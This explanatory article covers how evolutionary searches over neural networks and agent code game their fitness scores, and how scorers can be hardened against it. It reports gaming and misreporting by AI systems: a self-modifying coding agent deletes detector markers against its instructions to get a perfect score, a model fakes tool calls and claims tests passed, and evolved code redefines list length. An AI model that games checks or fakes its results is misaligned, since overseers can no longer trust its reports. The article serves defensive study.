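# Evolutionary search over neural networks: how fitness scores and novelty rewards are gamed

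## How evolutionary search over neural networks works, and what counts as gaming it

Neuroevolution is the use of evolutionary algorithms to design or train artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, and on how its units are connected, called its architecture. Most training calculates a gradient, which shows the direction to adjust each weight to improve the result. Evolutionary search skips this calculation and instead makes many variants of a network, scores each one, discards most of them and breeds new variants from the rest.

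The field is old by machine learning standards. NEAT, a method that evolves a network's connections together with its weights, dates from 2002, and *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) describes the work since then as a flexible alternative to gradient-based training. Part of its appeal is that the search needs only a score, so the test can be a video game, a simulated robot or a suite of software checks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) points out that scoring is also easy to spread over many machines, because they only have to exchange the scores.

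The drawback of selecting networks by a fitness score is that the score must capture everything the designers want. Anything they leave out has no effect on which variants survive.

### One generation

In *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017), Such, Madhavan and colleagues used about the simplest form of evolutionary search that works to evolve networks that play Atari video games from screen pixels. Each candidate, meaning one variant in the search, was a complete list of more than four million weights, and the population held 1,000 candidates.

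The first thousand have random weights. Each plays one full episode of the game, and its final game score is its fitness. The program keeps the top scorers as parents and drops the rest. To make a child it picks a parent at random, copies it and adds a little random noise to every weight:

θ′ = θ + σε

Here θ is the parent's weights, ε is noise drawn from a bell curve, and σ sets the size of the change. The program does this 999 times and fills the last place with an unaltered copy of the best candidate so far, a precaution called elitism. Then the new thousand play, and the loop repeats. Runs lasted between 348 and 1,834 generations. Many genetic algorithms also mix the weights of two parents, but Such and colleagues left that out for simplicity.

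Atari episodes begin with a random number of idle moves, so a mediocre network can score well by luck. Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues therefore tested the top 10 networks in each generation on 30 more episodes each before choosing the best. For the final result, they averaged the winner's scores over 200 new evaluations.

Selection alone is surprisingly effective. On two of the 13 games, Skiing and Venture, the search beat the final score of DQN, a standard gradient-based method, within one generation. Mutations had hardly begun to accumulate by then, so the high scores came mostly from picking the best of a thousand networks.

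### What the search can vary

A genetic algorithm like this one keeps individual winners. An evolution strategy, the other main way to search over weights, keeps one set of weights and moves it. Each round, the program makes N noisy copies, scores them, and shifts the weights towards the noise that scored well:

new θ = θ + α · (1/N) · (R₁ε₁ + … + R_Nε_N)

The εs are the noise in each copy, the Rs are the copies' scores relative to one another, and α is the step size. Each round keeps a weighted average of the copies rather than any single copy. Researchers now use this kind of search on large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) needed only 30 copies per round in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, while Sarkar and colleagues have used more than a million. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) compares the resulting models with ones trained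 by reinforcement learning (gradient-based training on rewards).

A search over architectures has two nested loops. In *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026), the outer loop picks an architecture. The inner loop runs that network in its task while the weights adapt to reward, then returns an estimated fitness. The search assigns this score to the architecture, but the score also depends on how well the weights happened to adapt in the time allowed.

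Merged models make for a much smaller search. Suppose ten specialists all started from the same base model. Subtract the base weights from each specialist's weights and the result is ten "task vectors", τ₁ to τ₁₀. A merged model is then

θ(λ) = θ_base + λ₁τ₁ + … + λ₁₀τ₁₀

and the candidate is just the ten mixing coefficients λ. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoGM*, searched over such coefficients with a small set of validation questions as the fitness test. Some searches go further and rearrange layers as well. In their survey of the field, Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, single out work by Akiba and colleagues that combined a Japanese language model with a mathematics model and got strong Japanese mathematical reasoning, which neither parent had.

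A candidate can also be a learning algorithm, the rule by which a network changes its weights. Its fitness is then how well a network learns under that rule. *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, which was posted in 2025 but whose references date it to around 1990, evolved local learning rules on tasks as small as Boolean functions of one variable, which nobody needs to learn in practice. This kind of work is now called "meta-learning", and Sarkar and colleagues list work by Goldie and colleagues from 2024 and 2025 among the uses of evolution for it.

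The newest kind of evolutionary search keeps the network's weights fixed and evolves the code around it. A language model rewrites an agent's program, meaning the tools, prompts and workflow through which a model acts, and a benchmark scores the result. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had coding agents rewrite their own code this way.

### Fitness and what it stands for

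Fitness is the number the search uses to rank candidates. Even in the easiest cases, it differs from the intended capability, which is what the designers want the winner to be able to do. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, gives the example of a designer who wants a legged robot to have a stable gait and measures how far it gets before it falls. Distance is a sensible measure, but Lehman and colleagues found that experimenters often overestimate how well their chosen measure captures the success they have in mind.

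Here, gaming means a rise in fitness without the gain in capability that the rise was meant to indicate. The definition is meant to cover both a candidate that crashes the scoring program and gets full marks, and one that happens to suit the particular questions on the test.

Capability can't be observed directly, so the practical measure is the proxy gap, which is a candidate's fitness minus its score on an independent test of the intended capability, with both on the same scale. For example, a merged model that correctly answers 60% of the validation questions used to compute fitness and 45% of a fresh set has a proxy gap of 15 points.

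It helps to split a fitness score into parts:

f = c + b + e

Here c is the candidate's true capability, expressed as the score it would get on a perfect and unlimited test. The random error e is the part of the score that would change if someone scored the same candidate again with fresh draws, such as new random starts or new questions. The systematic error b is the average fitness over endless re-scoring, minus c. The equation always holds because b is defined as the remainder, so it is useful for asking which term changed when a score changes.

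Two different problems contribute to b. A loophole is a flaw in the scoring procedure that gives a high score to a candidate that has not done the task. A mismatch occurs when the scoring works as written but the scored task differs from the real one. The Atari study shows how mismatch can persist despite careful measurement. Such and colleagues evaluated their winners from the same sort of random starts as in training. A harder test of generalization starts from positions sampled from human play, but they had no database of those. Two hundred fresh evaluations shrink e to almost nothing but do not reduce b, because all of them share it.

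The same caution applies to the independent measure. If it has the same flaw as the fitness test, that part of b appears in both numbers and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A small proxy gap is therefore reassuring only to the extent that the two tests differ.

### Why selection raises the error too

Candidates are ranked by the sum f, so any of the three terms can put a candidate at the top. Suppose that within one generation c, b and e are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1, 1 and 2. If a candidate scores 4 points above average, then on average 1 of those points comes from capability, 1 from systematic error and 2 from luck. Its children inherit roughly the same c and b but get a new random e. Ignoring the effect of new mutations, they average 2 points above the old mean, and 1 of those points comes from systematic error.

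Over many generations, selection uses up the easy improvements in capability, and the candidates end up with similar values of c. If they still differ in b, every further lasting rise in fitness comes from a rise in b. This is one mechanism behind Goodhart's law, which says that when people select hard on a measure, it stops being a good measure of what they wanted.

Many searches draw one set of questions and reuse it for every candidate. A candidate that happens to suit those questions passes the advantage on to its descendants, so error that began as e behaves like b.

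The merging experiments of Jiang and colleagues include a real case. They report both the validation scores used to steer the search and test scores that the search did not use. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the base model scored 0.271 on validation and 0.207 on test, while the evolved merge scored 0.429 and 0.224. Fitness rose by 0.158 but the test score rose by only 0.017, which widened the proxy gap from 0.064 to 0.205. Six of the ten alternatives in the same comparison scored slightly higher than the evolved merge on the test, and all six had lower validation scores.

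The MMLU-Pro validation scores are all multiples of 1/70, which suggests that the set had about 70 questions, while the other benchmarks had 200. If so, the entire rise in fitness came from 11 more correct answers, on questions that the search used repeatedly. The most likely explanation seems to be that the search fit to this small fixed set, but two pairs of scores are not enough to be certain.

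The same method did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It raised the validation score from 0.255 to 0.495 and the test score from 0.155 to 0.434, which is a real gain, and the gap between the two shrank from 0.100 to 0.061. The base model already had the gap of 0.100 before any search, which can happen when a validation set is easier than the test set. An error that all candidates share equally doesn't affect their ranking, so growth in the gap is the warning sign, rather than its size at any one point.

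### Gaming without intention

A candidate can game its fitness score without intending to. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality" of human creativity. In one of their cases, from 1997, students in a graduate course at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network whose output could encode very large coordinates, and it evolved to open with an extremely distant move. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited.

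The network took in a board and put out a move, with no information about any player's memory. Variants that happened to play far away won more, and the program copied them. Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often functionally simpler than achieving the desired result. If so, random changes will tend to produce the exploit first.

A language model that edits agent code can read the task description, whereas Gaussian noise has no connection to the scoring code. In the system of Zhang and colleagues, the parent agent also analyses the logs of its own benchmark run before proposing the next change. EvoGM falls between the two because it trains a small network on past winners and losers to propose new coefficients, but that network works only with coefficients and scores, never with the questions themselves. Language models make real improvements much easier to reach, which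 is why people use them, but they also make a different class of loophole reachable. Random mutation is very unlikely to find an exploit that needs five coordinated edits, each useless alone, but a model that can infer how the scoring works may write all five at once. The definition of gaming leaves open whether to call that intention. Either way, the test is whether fitness rose without the capability improving.

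### Drift, and what a growing gap looks like

A widening proxy gap should also be distinguished from genetic drift. In a finite population, some lineages die out by chance, and traits become more or less common for reasons unrelated to the score. Capability can rise or fall this way, and a skill that the score doesn't measure can decay as mutations accumulate. Drift moves scores in different directions across repeated runs and weakens as the population grows, whereas gaming consistently raises fitness because selection favors higher scores. A simple control is to run the same search with the fitness scores shuffled among the candidates before selection, which shows what changes occur without selection on the score.

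The invented numbers below are for the best coding agent in each of five generations. Fitness is the percentage of search tasks the agent solved, and the held-out result is the percentage it solved on a separate test that never influences the search.

| Generation | Fitness | Held-out result | Proxy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 40 | 2 |
| 2 | 48 | 41 | 7 |
| 3 | 55 | 40 | 15 |
| 4 | 61 | 41 | 20 |
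| 5 | 66 | 40 | 26 |

Anyone who logged only the fitness column would report a gain of 24 points. We can't tell from the 26-point gap alone whether b or e caused it, but re-scoring the generation 5 winner on fresh tasks of the same kind would help. If it gets 64, luck accounts for about 2 of the 26 points and systematic error for the other 24.

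## Writing the scoring function: loopholes that candidates find

Researchers were finding loopholes in their fitness scores long before language models could write code. Lehman and colleagues collected many cases, including the tic-tac-toe network that crashed its opponents. In another, Karl Sims evolved simulated swimming creatures controlled by small neural networks in the early 1990s. His simulator calculated motion in small time steps, and each step added a small error. Some creatures evolved to twitch tiny body parts very fast, which made the errors add up to free energy and drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

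In a more recent case, described in *Back to Basics* (2018), Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter evolved networks to play several Atari games, including Q*bert. One network finished the first level and then hopped around in a way that made the platforms blink. The game never advanced to level two, but the network kept gaining points until its score was close to a million.

These three searches went wrong in different ways. The tic-tac-toe tournament counted a crash as a win for the other side. Sims's simulator didn't check that energy was conserved. In Q*bert, the network's joystick moves disrupted the same program that kept score. Most of the loopholes in recent searches also involve a failure counted as a success, an output property that nobody checked, or a scoring system that the candidate could interfere with, and some involve two of these.

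### An output property that nobody checked

For every token (a word or part of a word) in its prompt, a language model stores intermediate results in the KV cache. For a long prompt, this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself, so engineers often discard most of it after the model has read the prompt and before it starts to answer. Deciding which tokens to keep is the hard part. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, searched for a program that makes this decision.

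Each candidate has one function that scores every token and another that returns the positions of the tokens to keep. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model proposes mutations as edits to the code. Fitness is a smaller Llama model's score on part of RULER, a benchmark of long-context tasks such as finding a fact buried in a long text. During the test, the Llama model's cache holds only the tokens that the candidate kept.

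Four of the runs started from the same simple scoring formula, to see whether the search could find a better family of formulas. Each run lasted 500 iterations. Two of them produced programs that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, supposedly while discarding 88% of the cache. The model scores 95.7 with the full cache.

That looked suspicious, so Poudel and colleagues inspected which tokens the two programs kept. They kept all of them. The original code for picking tokens was:

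`np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]`

`argpartition` returns every position in the prompt, rearranged so that the k highest-scoring ones come last, and `[-k:]` then takes the last k. In both runs, a mutation had deleted `[-k:]`, so on a prompt of 4,096 tokens, where the 88% setting leaves room for 491, the program returned all 4,096 positions. The surrounding code used the list without comparing its length with the budget.

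The fix was to check that the number of returned positions equals the budget. Poudel and colleagues also restored the missing characters in both programs and reran them.

| Policy | RULER score |
|---|---|
| Nothing discarded | 95.7 |
| FRC, the best policy from the wider project | 84.6 |
| ChunkKV, an existing hand-designed policy | 69.2 |
| First gamed program after the repair | 68.2 |
| Second gamed program after the repair | 27.0 |

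If we take the repaired scores as the measure of capability, the proxy gaps were 27.4 and 68.6 points. The loophole also hid the difference between the two programs. Once a program keeps everything, its token scores have no effect on the result, so the formula the search was supposed to improve changes only by genetic drift.

A program that fails the new check counts as invalid and gets no score. This is safer than giving it a low score, because a penalty has to outweigh whatever the program gains by breaking the rule, and nobody knows that amount in advance.

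A gap seems to remain for policies that keep or drop whole blocks of tokens, since these can't hit the budget exactly. Poudel and colleagues require only that the list of positions isn't empty, has no duplicates, stays within the prompt, and has the same length for every prompt in a batch. A policy that keeps every block meets these conditions. They propose a further check for programs that keep everything, which would catch this policy but not one that keeps 95%. Limiting the list's length to the budget plus one block would catch both.

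Many engineering tasks allow checks of this sort. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran three open-source search frameworks on ten problems in computer systems. They argue that these problems suit such search partly because it's easy to verify that a solution still works. A load balancer must schedule every task it receives, and a router must forward every packet. In one of their database problems, the evolved program could reorder a table's rows and fields but had to keep all of them. A program that drops difficult cases would look faster on all of these problems, so the check belongs in the scorer from the first run.

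Not every framework supplies such a check. ShinkaEvolve breeds only from programs that pass a correctness test, but Cheng and colleagues list OpenEvolve, the framework behind the cache search, as having no correctness gate, so its users have to write their own.

Mathematical problems can be harder to score, because a property may have to hold at infinitely many points. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent from Google DeepMind, on a large set of problems. They found that it exploited verifiers that checked a global condition at only a limited number of points. For example, a function that is supposed to be positive everywhere can pass such a check even if it dips below zero between the points.

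A finer grid only makes the dips narrower. To rule them out, the verifier can use a limit on how fast the function can change. Suppose the function's slope never exceeds M in size and the grid points are a distance h apart. Every point then lies within h/2 of a grid point, so the function can fall at most Mh/2 below its value there. If the verifier requires a value of at least Mh/2 at each grid point, instead of zero, the function can't be negative anywhere in between. However, this stricter test also rejects some functions that are never negative, and someone has to prove the limit M.

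### A failure counted as a success

A game of tic-tac-toe ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so tournament organisers need a separate rule for crashes. Making the crashed program forfeit is reasonable when students write the entries, since each student is responsible for their own bugs. The rule works badly as a fitness score because it rewards a network for its opponent's bugs. A similar problem occurred in early AlphaEvolve runs on a task where the scorer counted a missing reply as a success.

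The mistake is often a default value. A scorer that starts with zero errors and adds one for each error it detects will report zero errors if it fails before detecting any. The published code of Zhang and colleagues contains a small example in its coding agents, which tally test results while they work on a task. In one agent, if running the tests threw an error, the tally showed no passes, no failures and no errors. A later self-modification correctly changed this to one error.

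The same modification kept a fallback that counts every occurrence of the letters "ok" in the output as a pass. Some test programs print "not ok" when a test fails, which this code would record as one failure and one pass. The word "broken" would also count as a pass. This probably did little damage, because the agent accepts an attempt as its best only if the whole test command reports success, and the tally was for the agent's own use, not its fitness score. If the tally had been the fitness score, an agent could have raised it by printing "ok" many times.

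A scorer therefore needs separate labels for a valid result, a failed candidate and a failed scorer. The evaluator in Cheng and colleagues' table-reordering problem makes part of this distinction by recording whether a program ran to completion separately from how well it did. Separating the two kinds of failure matters for retries. If a machine runs out of memory for reasons unrelated to the candidate, scoring the candidate again is fair. But if every crash triggers a retry, a candidate that tends to crash when it is doing badly can discard its bad results.

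A quick way to find such mistakes is to score some useless candidates before the search starts, such as one that crashes, one that runs forever, one that returns nothing, and one that returns its input unchanged. If any of them outscores a weak but genuine candidate, the scoring function has a loophole. In the cache search, the relevant useless candidate keeps every token. Poudel and colleagues already knew it would score 95.7, because it was their baseline, but they didn't run it as a candidate to see whether the scorer would reject it.

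### A measuring instrument within the candidate's reach

Zhang and colleagues used their Darwin Gödel Machine mainly to raise scores on coding benchmarks, but they also tried it on the problem of hallucinated tool use. When its input got very long, the model inside their agents, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result instead of calling the tool. In the example they print, the model wrote that it had run six tests on a piece of database code and that all six had passed, when it hadn't run anything.

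They let the system evolve agents that would stop doing this. Each agent worked on three real software problems from SWE-bench. Three seemed enough because an agent that hallucinates on one task is likely to do it on others. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for a log without hallucinations, and only then up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, from 0 to 2.

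The system checked for hallucinated tool calls using special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever it really used a tool. A model that fakes a tool call may copy the format of real ones, so the detector treated markers in the model's own text as a sign of a fake.

The run lasted 150 iterations. Agent 96 scored 1.67, the second-highest result. Its ancestors first improved the logging of tool calls, then tried various ways to stop the hallucinations, such as deleting a fake call from the output when no tool had run. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model then had no markers to copy into its fake calls, so the detector found nothing. Zhang and colleagues report that the hallucination problem remained.

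The change looks harmless in the published code, and someone skimming a long list of changes could easily take it for tidying up. The new version still records the name, input and result of each tool call, and according to a comment, it uses a structured format instead of text markers.

If each task earned a whole number of points, a score of 1.67 means five points out of six, and the gamed agent would have beaten the honest one by a single point on a single task. Zhang and colleagues call agent 96 honest because they say it solved the problem to some extent without gaming. Whether they are right depends on what deleting the fake calls did, since the score would go up whether or not the deletion fixed the problem. If a fake call is deleted before the model rereads its own output, the model can't rely on a made-up test result, which is a real improvement. If it is deleted only from the log,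 the deletion only hides the evidence.

Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents during self-modification because they saw gaming more often when it was visible. They give no rate and describe only this one run in detail, so it's hard to tell how much hiding the code helped. It can't have been enough, because the detector read a log that the agent wrote, and the agent could change how it wrote the log without knowing how the detector worked.

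The obvious fix is for the program that executes the tools to keep its own list of calls, somewhere the agent can't write. The detector could then compare the model's claims with that list. Zhang and colleagues suggest a similar way to keep safety rules in place in a self-modifying system, using an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest and halt it.

#### When the scorer is locked

AlphaEvolve already has a lock of this kind. Its users provide a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function, and the search can't modify the evaluation function. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months. Gaming was still a frequent problem. One user found that a candidate "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length."

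This works because Python's `len(x)` runs a method that belongs to x and returns whatever number that method gives. If the candidate's code defines x, it also supplies the number. For example, an evaluator might score candidates on how many non-overlapping spheres they return, checking each sphere in the list and then counting them with `len`. A list of three valid spheres with a redefined length could score a million without any change to the evaluation function.

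To prevent this, a scorer can run the candidate in a separate process and accept only plain data from it, such as a text file of numbers. The scorer then builds its own list from those numbers and calculates every length, distance and total itself. This takes more work than calling the candidate's function directly, and it slows the search a little.

#### Partial credit

Some of the difficulty comes from people who change a score for good reasons. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues wanted to cut every edge of a shape with as few hyperplanes (flat cuts in a space of many dimensions) as possible. The score was the number of hyperplanes, so a program that almost succeeded with five scored as badly as one that was nowhere near. This gave the search no guidance. The mathematician asked whether partial scores were possible, but warned that cutting 99% of the edges is a very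 different problem from cutting all of them. The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

A simple version of such a score, where lower is better, is

score = k + p · m

Here k is the number of hyperplanes, m is the number of edges they miss, and p is the penalty per missed edge. A complete solution with six hyperplanes scores 6. If p is 0.1, an incomplete one with five hyperplanes and four missed edges scores 5.4, which is better. The search would then refine solutions that miss a few edges. If p is above 1, leaving out a hyperplane worsens the score even if only one edge is left uncut. But if p is very high, the original problem returns, because any change that temporarily misses an edge scores very badly.

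Cheng and colleagues recommend smooth scoring functions, and the hyperplane problem shows why they are useful. It is safer to use the smooth score to guide the search and a strict one to decide what counts as a result. One of the mathematicians asked for such a strict score, the best among candidates with no violations.

### Restricting what a candidate can edit

Another approach is to limit which code the search can change. Cheng and colleagues include "Prevent reward hacking by restricting edits" in their summary of advice, and they favour giving the model a small interface with little more than the function it has to improve. A full-file rewrite might lead to more gaming than a small edit because the language model writes every line again, including those it should leave alone, and can change any of them.

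The cache search, however, shows that keeping edits small doesn't solve the problem, because an edit's location matters more than its size. OpenEvolve already used search-and-replace edits, and the edit that broke the search removed five characters.

Poudel and colleagues had also tried to control that. For a later set of runs, they narrowed the editable part of the program to the formula that scores tokens, leaving the function that picks tokens outside the comment lines that mark the editable block. They planned three runs of 1,500 iterations each, at about a week per run, but two stalled and only one finished.

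By iteration 1,073, the best program in that run used the same three signals as FRC, the project's best policy, but weighted them differently. It scored 90.7 against FRC's 91.2 at a slightly milder compression setting. At iteration 1,264, another program took the lead with a score of 95.6, but it had lost the same five characters as before, this time from the function outside the editable block. The search didn't keep the legitimate program from iteration 1,073, so Poudel and colleagues had to recover it for their results.

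The comment lines had never restricted anything, because OpenEvolve's standard prompt didn't mention them and the code that applied the language model's edits didn't check where an edit fell. Earlier in the same run, a mutation had cut another part of the supposedly fixed code from 22 data fields to five. The length check can't have been working in this run either, since it would have rejected a program that kept every token. Poudel and colleagues attribute both failures to the same unenforced rule about the output.

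Three changes have been proposed. The function that applies edits should reject any outside the editable block, which takes about ten lines of code. The prompt should state that the block exists and that edits outside it will be discarded. The scorer should check for output of the wrong length and for programs that keep everything.

Rejecting edits by location would have stopped the edit at iteration 1,264, but it doesn't fully control what the program does when the candidate and scorer run in the same process. In Python, if a file defines the same function twice, the second definition replaces the first. If the editable block comes after the protected function, a candidate can redefine that function inside the block. It could also replace `argpartition` itself while the program is running. The check on the output is more reliable because it detects extra tokens regardless of how the candidate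 came to return them.

### Are these just ordinary bugs?

There is a good case that the scorers had bugs that better engineering would remove. The fix for the cache loophole was a check that any careful programmer might have written on the first day, and the fix for the false lock took ten lines. None of the repairs required new science, and a scorer that checks the right property shuts out every exploit that violates it, including those nobody has thought of.

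Still, a bug in a scorer behaves differently from a bug in most software. In most software, people run into a bug by accident, get annoyed and report it. In a search, the bug arrives as the best result so far. The number of attempts matters too. Suppose that one mutation in a thousand opens a particular loophole. A researcher who tries 100 programs by hand has about a 10% chance of ever meeting it:

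1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.10

For a search of 1,500 programs the figure is about 78%. One hit can be enough, because the search then ranks that program first and starts copying it. So a scorer needs to be much more robust than a test script that only its author will use.

AlphaEvolve is the best available test of how well good engineering can prevent gaming. After months of watching experts use it, its developers collected the common types of gaming in a prompt for a critique agent, a language model that reviews each experiment before it starts. Users could also test their evaluation function on a small scale first. Bäuerle and colleagues say that the critique agent was effective at spotting common loopholes, but new ones still commonly turned up during the search. One user said that when an experiment seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating.

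This evidence comes from interviews and logs, with no figure for how many of the 2,300 experiments involved gaming, with or without the critique agent. Bäuerle and colleagues also work on AlphaEvolve, and they acknowledge that the evidence for their tools' effectiveness is limited. Still, the reports show that gaming can happen even with a locked evaluator, a list of known tricks and users who are experts in their subject. Such a list can't be complete when the mutations come from a language model that can write new code.

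Poudel and colleagues suggest using a stronger language model for the mutations, arguing that a model that reasons is more likely to respect a rule that nothing enforces. They may be right, but agent 114 removed the markers despite an explicit instruction to leave them alone. A stronger model would also be better at writing things like a list with a false length. If a rule matters, it seems unwise to rely on the model that proposes the mutations to follow it.

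How far engineering can prevent gaming depends mostly on whether anyone can specify a correct answer. For the cache, a correct answer is a list of 491 different positions between 0 and 4,095, which a scorer can check completely. Candidates can't cheat the length check, so the scorer only has to measure how well the model answers. Nobody has a similar specification for "the model no longer makes up tool results". The detector looked for markers as a proxy, so even if the bug that agent 114 exploited were fixed and the detector were perfectly protected, it would still miss a made-up result that lacked the markers.

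We should also be careful about counting the published cases, because people investigated them for looking too good to be true. Two programs that discard 88% of a cache matched a model with its full cache, and an agent with two modifications got a perfect score. If a mutation had made the cache programs keep 20% of the tokens instead of 12%, the score might have gone up by a few points and passed for a modest success.

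## Measuring fitness with few trials: selecting for luck

A scorer without loopholes can still rank the wrong candidate first, because most fitness scores contain some luck. Training the same architecture from different random seeds produces different weights. A language model that samples its words may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If the scorer draws 200 questions from a large pool for each candidate, some candidates get easier questions than others. The random error e includes all of these effects.

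*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports a typical case, using NEAT to evolve pipelines of small language models that write code. The search ran each pipeline once, on 25 problems per generation, so solving one problem by luck raised a pipeline's score by 4 percentage points. Scores dropped by 5–7% when the experimenters averaged five runs, and the pipeline that did best in this re-test did not come from the search with the highest fitness.

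### How much of the winner's lead is real

Suppose that the candidates' true capabilities are normally distributed with mean μ, and that each score adds an independent normal error with mean zero. Leave out systematic error for now. Then f = c + e, and

var(f) = var(c) + var(e)

cov(c, f) = var(c)

The covariance is only var(c) because e has nothing to do with c. To predict c from f, the best straight line has a slope of cov(c, f)/var(f), and with normal variables no curve does better. So for a candidate whose score is f − μ above the mean, the expected true advantage is

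E[c − μ | f] = (f − μ) · var(c) / (var(c) + var(e))

The same fraction applies to the winner, because the search picks it by comparing scores and the other candidates' scores carry no information about its error. If the fraction is 0.25, then on average a quarter of the winner's lead is real and the rest is luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. Animal breeders use the same fraction to predict how much of the parents' advantage their offspring will keep, as Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

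If 100 candidates have true accuracies near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each answers its own random 200 questions, each score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.54 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3.54²) = 3.67 points. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores on average 9.2 points above the mean. But true differences in accuracy account for only 1/(1 + 12.5), or 0.074, of the variance in scores, so the winner's true accuracy is on average only 0.7 points above the mean.

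With 5,000 questions per candidate, the standard error falls to 0.71 points. The winner's measured score is now 3.1 points above the mean, and its true score is 2.0 points above it. The winner's measured score is lower than it was with fewer questions, but its true score is higher.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between overestimating the winner and choosing the wrong one. When 100 candidates are scored on 200 questions, the winner's score overstates its accuracy by 8.5 points. The truly best candidate would be about 2.5 points above the mean, and choosing by score loses only 1.8 points of accuracy compared with choosing that candidate. Multiplying every candidate's lead over the mean by 0.074 would correct the overestimate, but it wouldn't improve the choice, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

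### When the formula fails

The calculation assumes normal distributions, errors of equal size and fresh draws for every score. If some candidates get fewer trials than others, each candidate needs its own fraction, and the ranking can change. *SAGE* (2026) applies this version of the correction to a prompt search. In simulations for *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), corrected estimates stayed unbiased after selection wherever the cut-off was, if the assumed distribution of true effects was correct.

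The true effects of real candidates don't follow a normal distribution exactly. Hu and Tang had Qwen language models rewrite their own instructions, four rewrites at a time, and scored every rewrite on 600 separate items to estimate its true effect closely. A few rewrites were disastrous, which gave the true effects a long lower tail, and the formula that assumes a normal distribution somewhat overestimated how much of a lead was real. Its predicted fraction was off by 0.064 on average. When they selected on 16 items, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over its generation was real, depending on the model and task.

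The formula can't detect a loophole either. In the 200-question example, a candidate that scored 90% would be 11 standard errors above the mean, which is too far to be luck. The formula would still give an estimated real advantage of 3 points, although the candidate may have learned nothing.

The fraction var(c)/(var(c) + var(e)) is easy to estimate by scoring a group of candidates twice, with fresh randomness each time. If there is no systematic error, the two scores share only c, so their correlation across candidates equals the fraction. A systematic error would repeat in both scores and look like capability. In *Heed the Noise in Performance Evaluations in Neural Architecture Search*, Dushatskiy, Alderliesten and Bosman (2022) found a rank correlation below 0.1 between scores from two training seeds among the top 20% of networks that one search had tried. Selection tends to lower the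 fraction as a search progresses, because the survivors become more alike in capability while the noise stays the same.

### Giving every candidate the same questions

In the example above, a candidate could win by drawing easy questions. If all the candidates answer the same questions, an easy draw raises every score and doesn't affect the ranking. A candidate can still be lucky if the questions happen to suit it better than the other candidates.

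Hu and Tang separate the error into these shared and individual parts. For candidates with similar accuracy, the individual part has a variance of about q/(2n), where n is the number of questions and q is the fraction of questions that exactly one of two candidates gets right. If q is 20% for any two candidates and there are 200 questions, the individual error is 2.2 points instead of 3.54. The best of 100 candidates then scores 6.1 points above the average score, but its capability is 1.0 point above the average capability.

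The benefit of giving candidates the same questions depends on how alike the candidates are. Two candidates that each score 50% and whose answers are unrelated would disagree on half the questions, and sharing the questions would gain nothing. Evolutionary searches often compare small variations on one parent, so they should benefit more than most. But the winner's absolute score will be too high if the shared questions happened to be easy.

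*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) supports this with replays of 24 searches over the code around language models. For the same evaluation budget, giving all candidates the same informative questions made comparisons between similar candidates more reliable than using random questions or different questions for each candidate. Testing on random subsets of the full set of 300 questions produced candidates close in quality to those from full testing. If the subset never changes, a candidate that scores well on it by luck keeps that advantage, so it is safer to draw new questions each generation and rescore the surviving parents on them.

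### Lucky seeds in a search for probes

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. These probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each candidate was a program that defined a probe and how to train it. One large run started from a simple design called an attention probe, then generated and scored about 2,500 candidates.

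Fitness was the largest of several weighted error rates on validation data, with lower scores being better. False alarms on ordinary prompts had a weight of 200 and missed attacks a weight of 4, so a rise of 0.1 percentage points in false alarms counted as much as a rise of 5 points in missed attacks. A small difference between two training runs of the same program could therefore change its score a lot.

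The best validation error fell steeply early in the run. Kramár and colleagues believe this came from "climbing randomness", because some seeds happened to suit the weighting. The evolved programs improved less on the test data than the search curve suggested.

Luck alone would produce a curve of this shape. If every program were equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the best of the first 10 would look about 1.5 standard errors better than average, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 2,500 about 3.5. Nearly half of the false gain would come from the first 10 programs.

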